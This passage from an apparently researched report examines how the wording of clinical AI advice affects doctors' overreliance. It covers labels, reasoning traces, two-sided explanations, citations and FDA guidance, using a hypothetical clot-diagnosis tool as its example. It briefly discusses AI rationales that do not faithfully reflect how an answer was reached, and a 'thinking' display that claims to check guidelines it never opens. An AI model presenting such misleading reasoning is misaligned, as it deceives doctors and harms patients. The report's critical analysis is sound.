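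Even the lower ratings didn't reappear in Gaube and colleagues' 2023 experiment, where all the advice was correct. They found no significant effect of the label on quality ratings, but radiologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses under the AI label, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale. There are good reasons to tell professionals that advice comes from an AI, but a designer shouldn't count on the label to prevent overreliance.

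Adding an explanation to an AI's advice may not change its influence either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most.

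The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml with it. Other doctors' doses shifted them by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the advice's source, because the other doctors had prescribed different doses from the AI's. There was no agreed right dose, so the shifts show that the advice influenced prescriptions but not whether it improved them.

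The doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some said the listed factors seemed physiologically implausible. Vendors shouldn't assume that adding an explanation to an instruction will make doctors check the instruction.

### What the FDA requires

In the United States, the form of the advice can help determine whether software is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees it and may require review before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the law. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

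1. It isn't meant to analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker doesn't intend her to "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" in diagnosing or treating a patient.

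The FDA counts a list of options as a recommendation, whether or not the software ranks them, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives only that option, provided it meets the other conditions.

This differs from the distinction between instructions and descriptions. "Pulmonary embolism likely" doesn't tell the doctor to do anything, but FDA could still treat it as a specific diagnostic output. The clot tool also has a problem with independent review, because FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time for it when a decision is urgent. The guidance classes an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, so a tool that warns emergency doctors about a clot would probably be one too, even under the heading "Suggestion". According to an analysis in the National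 Law Review, "time-critical" could cover many health care settings.

For less urgent tools, independent review depends on what the software shows. In one of FDA's examples, a ranked list of cancer drugs qualifies for the exclusion because the software identifies the full reports of the studies behind the list and the studies that best match the patient, which gives the doctor enough to check it. A ranked list of depression treatments doesn't qualify when the software leaves out this information.

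A plausible rationale is a poor substitute for this information. FDA says that professionals benefit from understanding how the software's logic applied to the patient, and an unfaithful rationale would mislead them about that. The agency also recommends telling them how the maker developed and validated the software, though this may not change how they feel about the software. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment with 420 US physicians, found that more information about a hypothetical tool made no significant difference to physicians' confidence or to how effective they thought the tool was. These were self-reports, so the information might still help someone who wanted to check an answer.

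A vendor has a legal incentive to offer several options instead of one. But in the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw several options did about as well as those with no AI. Adding weak alternatives to stay outside the device rules could therefore make a tool harder to use without making it safer.

### Match the wording to the decision

| Wording | What speaks for it | Signs that it is failing |
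|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It is quick to read and gives the professional a definite plan to correct. It suits urgent decisions where the tool has done well on similar cases. | Professionals accept wrong answers about as often as right ones, or almost never adjust a plan. |
| Suggestion | It leaves room for facts missing from the record and for cases with several reasonable treatments. | Professionals nearly always take the first option, stop considering treatments that aren't listed, or lose time working out why the options conflict. |
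| Description | Professionals can check the findings against the patient or document, and a biased model may have less influence. | Professionals overlook correct warnings, treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear, or fail to notice that a finding is missing. |

If a vendor can't show that the rationale is faithful, a description is the safest starting point, because the doctor can still check the findings at the bedside. The display should include findings that count against a clot, such as the normal blood test, and list any missing results. None of these experiments varied whether the rationale was faithful, so this advice is based on what the doctor can check, not on a measured benefit.

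A hospital could add a recommendation if doctors using the description alone miss too many clots. It should then count separately how often they accept the tool's answer when it is right and when it is wrong, because an overall acceptance rate of 90% might mean that the tool is usually right or that the doctors have stopped checking.

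## Decide whether to show the rationale as the model's reasoning

A vendor whose rationale has done well in faithfulness tests could honestly label the three sentences about the clot "Model's reasoning". The hospital would still have to judge whether doctors make better decisions when they see the reasoning.

The main argument for showing the rationale is that a reader may find a faulty step in it. Suppose the doctor reads that the woman had a knee replaced three weeks ago, and then finds an old, faded scar on the knee. The doctor now knows that the date in the record is wrong and that the case for a clot is weaker. If the screen had shown only "Pulmonary embolism likely", she would have had no reason to connect the scar with the diagnosis. Some people do seem to read reasoning this way. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users of reasoning models said they sometimes or often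 reviewed the models' reasoning. The researchers chose them for their experience, though, and an emergency doctor has less time.

The argument against showing the rationale as the model's reasoning is that a detailed explanation persuades people whether or not it is right. A fast heart rate also fits pneumonia, but a doctor who has just read an explanation linking the knee, the calf and the lung may stop considering pneumonia. *Critical or Compliant?* found that 27.5% of participants whose rationale had a planted omission missed it and also reported high agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions.

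These arguments predict different results. If seeing the reasoning helps readers find faulty steps, they should accept fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. If it only persuades them, they should accept more of both. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these effects, because either could raise it. Suppose doctors working alone get 65% of cases right, and their tool gets 80% right. A rationale that persuaded them to accept every answer would raise their accuracy to 80%, even though they would catch none of the tool's errors.

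### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

Doctors often know things that aren't in the record. The woman might mention that her left calf has been bigger than her right since she broke the leg as a child. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect this kind of knowledge.

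Their 752 online participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, first alone and again after seeing an AI's recommendation. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had the same two scores, for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the other scores in the formula that determined the correct answers. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

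| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In every group, participants used the extra score to disagree with the AI more often and make more accurate decisions. But those who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more than those who didn't, and they gained less from the extra score. The effect is small, less than one extra agreement per person over 20 candidates, but it appeared even though participants had already made their own decision and knew what the AI was missing.

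The difference in gains may overstate the harm. Each gain is the rise in accuracy from the first 20 candidates to the last 20. Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, when the AI was the better judge, and a group that starts higher has less room to gain. Part of the shortfall of two or three points may therefore reflect higher accuracy at the start rather than lower accuracy at the end.

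Participants read a rewritten version of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, not the raw record. The researchers used a prompt to turn the reasoning into three reasons for the decision. The prompt called for a first-person narrator who seemed to be "figuring things out in the moment". The brief version kept only one line of argument. In one example, the narrator recalls that the company rejected a past applicant with the same experience and a much better education, and concludes that it shouldn't hire the current candidate either. The comparison is sensible, but the past applicant may have scored badly on personality fit, which the AI couldn't see.

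A text that consists of reasons for a decision also leaves out most of the doubts and false starts that raw reasoning tends to contain, and these might have made readers more cautious. The result therefore applies best to polished reasoning. It is still useful to a hospital, because many commercial tools also show users a shortened version of the model's reasoning.

The experiment tested the display's content, not its label. Participants in the group without reasoning watched a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" for about as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. All three groups therefore had grounds to believe that the AI had reasoned about the candidate, but only two could read an account of that reasoning.

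Hiring by formula is also very different from medicine, although more than half of the participants reported some hiring experience. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) is a little closer to professional work because it studied tutors judging tutoring decisions with an AI's help. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only the suggestion were wrong 66.0% of the time, and those who also saw written reasoning were wrong 75.0% of the time. For lay participants, the figures were 75.5% and 79.7%. Across both groups, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect.

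### When the reader can't check the answer

Chen, Gao and Liang gave participants knowledge that the AI lacked. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, instead looked for people who would struggle to check the AI's answer. They recruited high school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

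The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer alone.**
- **Reasoning trace.** This was the full text that DeepSeek R1 generated before its answer.
- **Summary.** Another model condensed the trace.
- **One-sided explanation.** Another model argued that the answer was correct.
- **Two-sided explanation.** Another model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

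To see whether these texts helped anyone catch errors, a reader needs to know how many wrong answers people accepted. This follows from two standard measures. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. When there are as many wrong answers as right ones,

acceptance of wrong answers = recall × (1/precision − 1).

With the reasoning trace, recall was 76.0% and precision 57.9%. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, participants therefore accepted about 131 in total, made up of 76 right answers and about 55 wrong ones, which means they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also report this rate directly, and their figures differ slightly from the calculated ones.

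| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, calculated | Wrong answers accepted, reported | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 53% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 55% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 52% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 47% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

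Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (the last column of the table), but that share was highest when people saw only the answer. People who saw a trace accepted more answers overall, 64.5% against 57.3%, but the entire increase came from right answers. The paper's warning fits the one-sided explanation better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

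They also describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition in which people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. But people who saw summaries also did both, by smaller margins.

However, the experiment had too few people to rank the five conditions with confidence. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements, and people accepted only seven fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about 7 points in favour of the answer alone to 21 points in favour of the two-sided explanation. The real interval is probably wider, because each person made several judgements. For the reasoning trace, the same calculation gives an interval from 14 points fewer wrong acceptances to 14 points more, so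 the experiment neither shows nor rules out that traces increase overreliance. The clearest difference is that people accepted more right answers with a trace, but even that interval runs from about 2 to 28 points.

The researchers changed the label along with the content. Traces and summaries appeared under "AI reasoning", while the one-sided explanation began with "This answer may be correct because". The word "may" could have made some readers more careful, or readers might not have noticed it.

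Palod and colleagues' later analyses point to another problem with choosing a display by asking users what they like. After each judgement, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. However, a different model had written the one-sided explanations from the question and the finished answer, without access to how DeepSeek R1 had reached that answer, so the participants' sense of understanding was mistaken.

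Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they called it unhelpful. They judged the answer correctly 55.8% and 66.7% of the time, respectively. Palod and colleagues conclude that the more convincing a text is, the worse people become at spotting errors. That may be so, but participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful only because they had just rejected the answer.

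Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they already knew the answer, they did best with the AI's answer alone, judging 80.0% correctly, compared with 63.6% with a trace. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they did worst with the answer alone, judging 46.7% correctly, compared with 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with a two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation worked best only for problems that participants thought they might solve with more time. These comparisons use even fewer judgements, but it makes sense that people who can solve a problem themselves would benefit least from seeing someone else's working.

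### Argue against the answer as well as for it

A two-sided explanation is still worth testing, partly because it isn't presented as an account of how the model reached its answer, so it can be useful even if it doesn't reflect that process.

However, the arguments against the AI's answer have to be about the specific case. In one of Palod and colleagues' problems, the AI evaluates an integral correctly. The text against its answer lists mistakes that someone might make, such as dropping a factor of one half, but doesn't point to any in the solution. In medicine, "Her blood test was normal, which makes a clot less likely" would help a doctor judge the AI's diagnosis, but "The heart rate may be inaccurate" wouldn't, because it is true of any patient.

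A two-sided explanation has to include arguments against the first-choice diagnosis. Listing other diagnoses isn't enough, because the text typically explains why each alternative is less likely, so most of the arguments support the first choice.

A two-sided explanation can also make people reject right answers. Compared with the reasoning trace, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers and of right answers by about 7 points each. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so these effects cancelled out, and accuracy was 60.4% in both conditions. A hospital would buy a more accurate tool. Suppose the tool is right for 900 patients out of 1,000 and the same differences hold. Doctors who saw two-sided explanations would then reject about 7 more wrong answers than those who saw traces, but also about 66 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than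 nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The case for two-sided explanations is stronger at a hospital that would otherwise show no reasoning, because people who saw them accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw the answer alone.

### What visible thinking does to impressions

People may also form an opinion of a system from its displayed thinking before they judge any of its answers. In *Watching AI Think*, 234 online participants each asked a chatbot for help twice, once with a habit and once with a difficult feeling. Before the chatbot's suggestion, some saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds, which stressed either emotional support or expertise, depending on their group. The control group saw no panel.

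The panel contained statements of values, not steps towards an answer. One expertise panel contained a promise of information "grounded in reliable knowledge and best practices". The researchers generated the suggestions with the same prompt in every group, so this promise did not affect them.

The panels did affect what people thought of the chatbot. People who saw the expertise panel rated their sense of understanding and trust at 71.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 in the control group. Those who saw the emotional panel gave higher ratings for empathy (55.6 against 45.8) and warmth. One participant said that the expertise panel "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". That participant took a statement with no bearing on the advice as information about where the advice came from.

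Ratings of competence didn't differ significantly between the groups. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, similarly found that a brief rationale didn't reliably make an AI assistant seem more intelligent to 270 Reddit users. People seem to like a system more, or trust its intentions more, when it shows its reasoning, without necessarily thinking it more competent.

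Some of the effect may also come from the five-second pause. One participant gained confidence because the chatbot "was really processing before responding". Others expected more from the chatbot after reading its thinking and were disappointed by a basic reply. The researchers asked about participants' willingness to follow the advice but didn't measure whether they did, so the results are about trust rather than reliance.

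The vendor of a clinical tool might fill the seconds before an answer with a line such as "Checking current guidelines". If the software doesn't open any guidelines at that point, the line is false, and the doctor may trust the diagnosis more because of it.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The results so far come mostly from people outside medicine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per patient. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of picking from a list.

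One group of doctors worked without AI. The others each saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. They counted a doctor as following the AI when the doctor's diagnosis matched the AI's single diagnosis or the first one on its list of five.

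| | Short output | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice | 80% |
| Doctors' accuracy, compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
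| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the doctors without AI. It also beat the group with the short output by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped doctors recognise when to follow the AI and when to override it.

The table only partly supports this. If doctors had used the explanations to find faulty steps, they should have followed fewer wrong diagnoses than the doctors with the short output, but they followed about as many. They should also have been more wary of a right diagnosis when its explanation was wrong, yet they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the explanation was correct. This suggests that doctors either missed the errors or didn't let them affect the diagnosis. The small difference doesn't mean that errors made the explanations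 more persuasive, because the cases differed, and some were probably easier. A doctor who can see the right diagnosis on the scan has good reason to accept it whatever the explanation says, but she may then carry a false statement about the patient into the next decision.

Some of the gain comes from better AI output. Asking GPT-4 for a step-by-step explanation changed its diagnoses as well as the text around them. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with the step-by-step explanation, compared with 15 with the short output. The 7.2-point advantage is about one and a half more correct diagnoses per doctor, so the AI's one extra correct answer could account for a good part of it.

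The researchers tried to separate the two effects. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step group kept its advantage. But the step-by-step explanation had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three outputs or wrong in all three. In those cases, the step-by-step group was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the short output and 95.8% for the list of five.

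This second check is cleaner but weaker. Judging by the reported percentages, only eight of the 20 cases seem to have qualified. The doctors without AI already got 77.6% of them right, which left little room for any explanation to help. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the check also excludes the cases where the AI's support made the most difference. A vendor can't promise a hospital a 12-point gain from adding an explanation to the diagnoses its tool already produces, though the check doesn't prove that step-by-step explanations are useless.

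The extra text may also have made doctors spend longer on each case. The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words, about three times the length of the short ones. After the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the outputs and the doctors' answers, the gain over no AI fell from 12.2 points to 4.6. If a longer explanation helps by slowing doctors down, that is still a benefit, but an emergency department may not have the extra time.

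When the first choice in the list of five diagnoses was wrong, doctors still followed it 63.3% to 80.0% of the time, although designers might expect a list of alternatives to encourage doctors to reconsider. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so doctors stop searching for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

Even a larger benefit from step-by-step text would not justify the heading "Model's reasoning". In the example Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 names a cancer that has spread from the eye before it lists the findings that support this answer, so the list can't have led to the answer. "Supporting findings" would be a more accurate heading.

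### When to show the reasoning

Showing the AI's reasoning seems most likely to help when the AI is the better judge and its reader has no extra information, as with the first 20 job candidates. An emergency doctor usually has extra information. She has examined the woman, heard her story and perhaps seen the scar on her knee. If a display makes the doctor a little more inclined to agree with the AI, she may benefit less from what she knows.

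Unless the hospital has good evidence that the rationale is faithful, it should show only the facts that a doctor can check. If it has that evidence, it could reasonably show the reasoning to doctors who have time to compare it with the patient. In the hiring experiment, brief reasoning was about as persuasive as extensive reasoning, so shortening the text will save time but probably won't make doctors less likely to defer to it.

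The vendor should also avoid tidying up the reasoning. If it went back and forth between a clot and pneumonia, a summary that mentions only the clot hides the most useful part. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which visible inconsistencies reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers. A designer could also state beside each answer what information the model lacked, for example "This answer does not use your examination findings". Chen, Gao and Liang's participants knew what their AI was missing and still agreed with it more when they saw its reasoning, so such a reminder may not be enough. Nobody appears to have tested one beside every answer.

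The hospital can use the full trace without showing it to doctors. It can store whatever reasoning text the vendor provides and let a safety team read it after a mistake. If the text mentions the order for a lung scan, the team has a lead to test, but it should test the order's influence even if the text doesn't mention it.

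## Decide whether to present the rationale as evidence

A vendor that can't show that its model's rationale is faithful can still give doctors useful evidence, such as a link to the surgical record or a blood test result that counts against the model's answer. Doctors can check this evidence without knowing how the model produced its answer.

Clinicians may prefer this kind of material anyway. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) follows a team building a system to predict cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians wanted something to compare with their own judgement, which surprised the developers, who had assumed they wanted technical explanations of the system's inner workings.

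### What sources add to an answer

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its responses came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

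| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta's answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

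The researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend and took the source links from a different product, Perplexity, so neither the explanations nor the sources showed what had produced the answers. The sources still helped people reject wrong answers, which is good evidence that checkable material can be useful alongside an unfaithful rationale. However, the links were all real and relevant, and the participants were laypeople answering questions that most people get wrong.

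At the rates in the table, showing sources alone leads to more correct decisions than showing sources with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If a hospital's tool is right for 900 patients out of 1,000, adding the explanation to the sources would lead doctors to accept about 59 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. Leaving the explanation out would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

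Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions, so those three answers may just have been easier to recognize as wrong. Still, a vendor that edits out contradictions before users see them may be removing a useful warning.

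### Citations that nobody opens

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they did not. They chose whether to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even participants who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

Citations that readers don't open can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to judge. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten of their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant pages found by a web search, while others saw citations drawn at random from those for other people's questions.

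People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for only 9.77% of the answers that had any. When they did check random citations, they trusted the answers (average rating 7.55) no more than answers without citations (7.73).

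"Checking" here only meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address, so even fewer people may have read the page. Ding and colleagues also measured trust rather than reliance. But their result is a problem for any vendor that offers citation numbers as proof of quality, because readers may credit the tool for sources unrelated to its answer.

### Link each claim to a passage

A link to a 15-page paper leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface meant to find it for them. One language model answers a question about a set of papers. A second model breaks the answer into separate claims and matches them with claims and passages in the papers. Teal cards show the matched claims, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out.

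In a test of PaperTrail, 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source text when they clicked on a highlighted sentence. Both interfaces showed evidence, but PaperTrail used a different format and added the omitted claims.

With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. Their reliance was measured on a scale where 1 meant leaving the draft unchanged. It averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use, and one described it as cluttered on a small laptop screen.

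Lack of time may explain why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half the participants mentioned the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

The reliance score is also a problem because it counts edits rather than mistakes. Someone who checks a draft carefully and finds nothing wrong gets the same score as someone who never reads it. One participant reported making no edits but asking questions to verify the responses. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts, so the experiment can't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone catch one.

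### When every citation is real

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case that Biswas and Lin mention, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious cases generated by an AI system. A reader can catch an invented source by trying to open it. A misleading selection of real sources is harder to catch. Suppose the clot tool displays these claims under "Evidence", each with a link:

| Claim | What the doctor finds when she opens the link |
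|---|---|
| Her heart rate is 112. | A reading of 112 in today's chart |
| She had a knee replaced three weeks ago. | A surgical note with the right date |
| Her left calf is swollen. | The triage nurse's description of the swelling |
| Recent surgery makes a clot more likely. | A sentence in the hospital's guideline that says so |

Every link works and every passage supports its claim, but the woman has pneumonia. The tool doesn't cite the chest X-ray in her record, which shows signs of infection, or her normal D-dimer, a blood test whose result is usually raised when someone has a clot.

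Some invented numbers illustrate how much the omission matters. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with the cited findings have a clot, and the blood test is normal for 3 of those 60 and for 20 of the other 40. Of the 23 patients with a normal test, only 3, or 13%, have a clot. A 13% chance may still justify a scan, but it doesn't justify "Pulmonary embolism likely". The X-ray would probably lower the figure further.

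Opening the four links would only make the doctor more confident in the wrong diagnosis. To catch the error, she would have to notice what is missing from the screen, and readers in *Critical or Compliant?* missed omissions more often than any other planted error. Evidence also doesn't stop doctors from abandoning a correct diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians became more accurate with AI help, but they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one.

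PaperTrail's red cards suggest a partial remedy. The clot tool could have a second list, headed "Findings that don't fit a clot", containing the blood test and the X-ray. The hospital would have to test whether the software finds such results reliably, because a list left empty by mistake would be falsely reassuring.

### Which findings change a doctor's thinking

An interface can show many kinds of evidence, and doctors don't use them all in the same way. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat an interface as a collection of cues, each a piece of information that might influence a decision. They observed six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four complex sepsis patients, three with an AI display and one without. The displays varied in content and drew on eight kinds of cue, two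 of them about other clinicians' choices.

| Cue | What physicians did |
|---|---|
| A treatment named on the screen | For one patient, 12 of the 19 who saw a mention of diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them. Only 1 of the 6 without AI did. |
| Unusual features of the patient | Four of the five who saw a flag for past heart valve disease looked for further signs, then decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. |
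| What other clinicians had done | Some gained confidence when others had chosen the same plan. Some reconsidered when few had. |
| Difference in predicted risk between treatments | Some used it to choose between two plausible plans. When there was no difference, some felt free to follow their usual practice. |
| Risk score | A high or low score could confirm a plan. A middling one led some to gather more information, for instance by trying a small amount of fluid. |
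| Recommended plan | Some accepted it, some adjusted it, and others worked out why they disagreed. |
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | The researchers observed no influence. |

The last cue most resembles the clot tool's original rationale, which lists facts that fit the expected pattern. The valve disease flag worked more like the normal blood test would. It didn't fit the rest of the case, so physicians went back to the record, where a recent heart scan showed no current valve disease. This suggests that a designer with little space should prioritize findings that don't fit.

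Displays that seem neutral may still influence physicians. The treatment cue could make them consider a treatment just by naming it, whatever the AI reported about it. Likewise, a list of evidence that names only a clot may steer a doctor towards that diagnosis, even without a recommendation.

These observations come from a small study, with only five or six decisions for each display and patient. Physicians may also have responded to cues without mentioning them. The cases had no agreed right answer, so a cue that changed a physician's mind didn't necessarily improve the decision. Evidence can also make a decision feel harder. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier sepsis study, explanations raised clinicians' confidence but made cases seem more difficult, perhaps because clinicians considered more factors.

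### Argue for two answers

A designer can go further and withhold the AI's verdict. Palod and colleagues tested two-sided explanations alongside a single answer. A "judicial" design instead presents the case for each of two competing answers and leaves the decision to the doctor.

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. The specialists first diagnosed each X-ray alone. They then saw two versions of it, one with areas highlighted to support a diagnosis of fracture and the other with different areas highlighted to oppose it, and could change their answer.

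In *How to Explain in XAI*, Fregosi reports that the specialists were at least as accurate overall after seeing the two arguments as before. Experienced clinicians improved significantly, by about one standard deviation. Less experienced ones became slightly more confident but not significantly more accurate, perhaps because comparing the arguments took too much effort.

This is encouraging, but the study had no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without the AI, and a second look alone might have helped. It also didn't compare the two cases with a single AI verdict. Fregosi plans to make this comparison in a follow-up with clinicians and medical students, and expects the single verdict to produce more accurate diagnoses and the judicial design to give participants a stronger sense of responsibility. A hospital with a very accurate tool would lose useful information by hiding its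 verdict.

"Case for a fracture" and "Case against a fracture" would be more accurate headings for these arguments than "Evidence". Fregosi describes the arguments as persuasive and "not necessarily factual", and at least one of the two always supports a wrong answer.

Other ways of presenting alternatives look promising. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents deliberate over a patient's prognosis. Clinicians gave it higher ratings for helping them recognise alternative interpretations, and they went back to the patient's data when the agents disagreed. The study measured how well supported clinicians felt, not whether they relied on the right outputs. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 people. Explanations contrasting two answers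 improved people's own decision-making more than one-sided explanations did, with no loss of accuracy.

### When a display earns the label

A vendor should use the heading "Evidence" only if the display meets four conditions:

1. **The source opens at the passage.** The link for the knee operation should open at the date of the surgery, not on the first page of a long record. Biswas and Lin found that 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no link or source in the released data, although users may have seen one on screen.
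2. **The passage supports the claim.** Someone should check a sample by hand, because most readers won't. Software can help, but in tests on two sets of scientific texts, PaperTrail's method for extracting claims recovered only 62% and 88% of the reference claims.
3. **The display includes contrary findings.** It should also list important results that are missing or still pending, so that the doctor doesn't mistake a gap in the record for a normal result.
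4. **The reader has time to look.** In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. For an emergency doctor, the screen should show "D-dimer normal" with the time of the test, and not just a link to the laboratory report.

If the display meets the first two conditions but omits contrary findings, "Findings that support a clot" is a more honest heading. It at least shows the doctor that the list is one-sided, though no heading can make up for a lack of time.

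Even a display that meets all four conditions can mislead a doctor about how the model works. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and one of them took a citation to mean that the answer "came from this source". A doctor could similarly assume that the tool diagnosed a clot because of the findings it lists, when it had relied only on the order for a lung scan. The vendor could add a line such as "The tool may not have used these findings to reach its answer". None of these studies tested such a line or compared the heading "Evidence" with another heading over the same material.

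## Allow for expertise when explained medical advice is wrong

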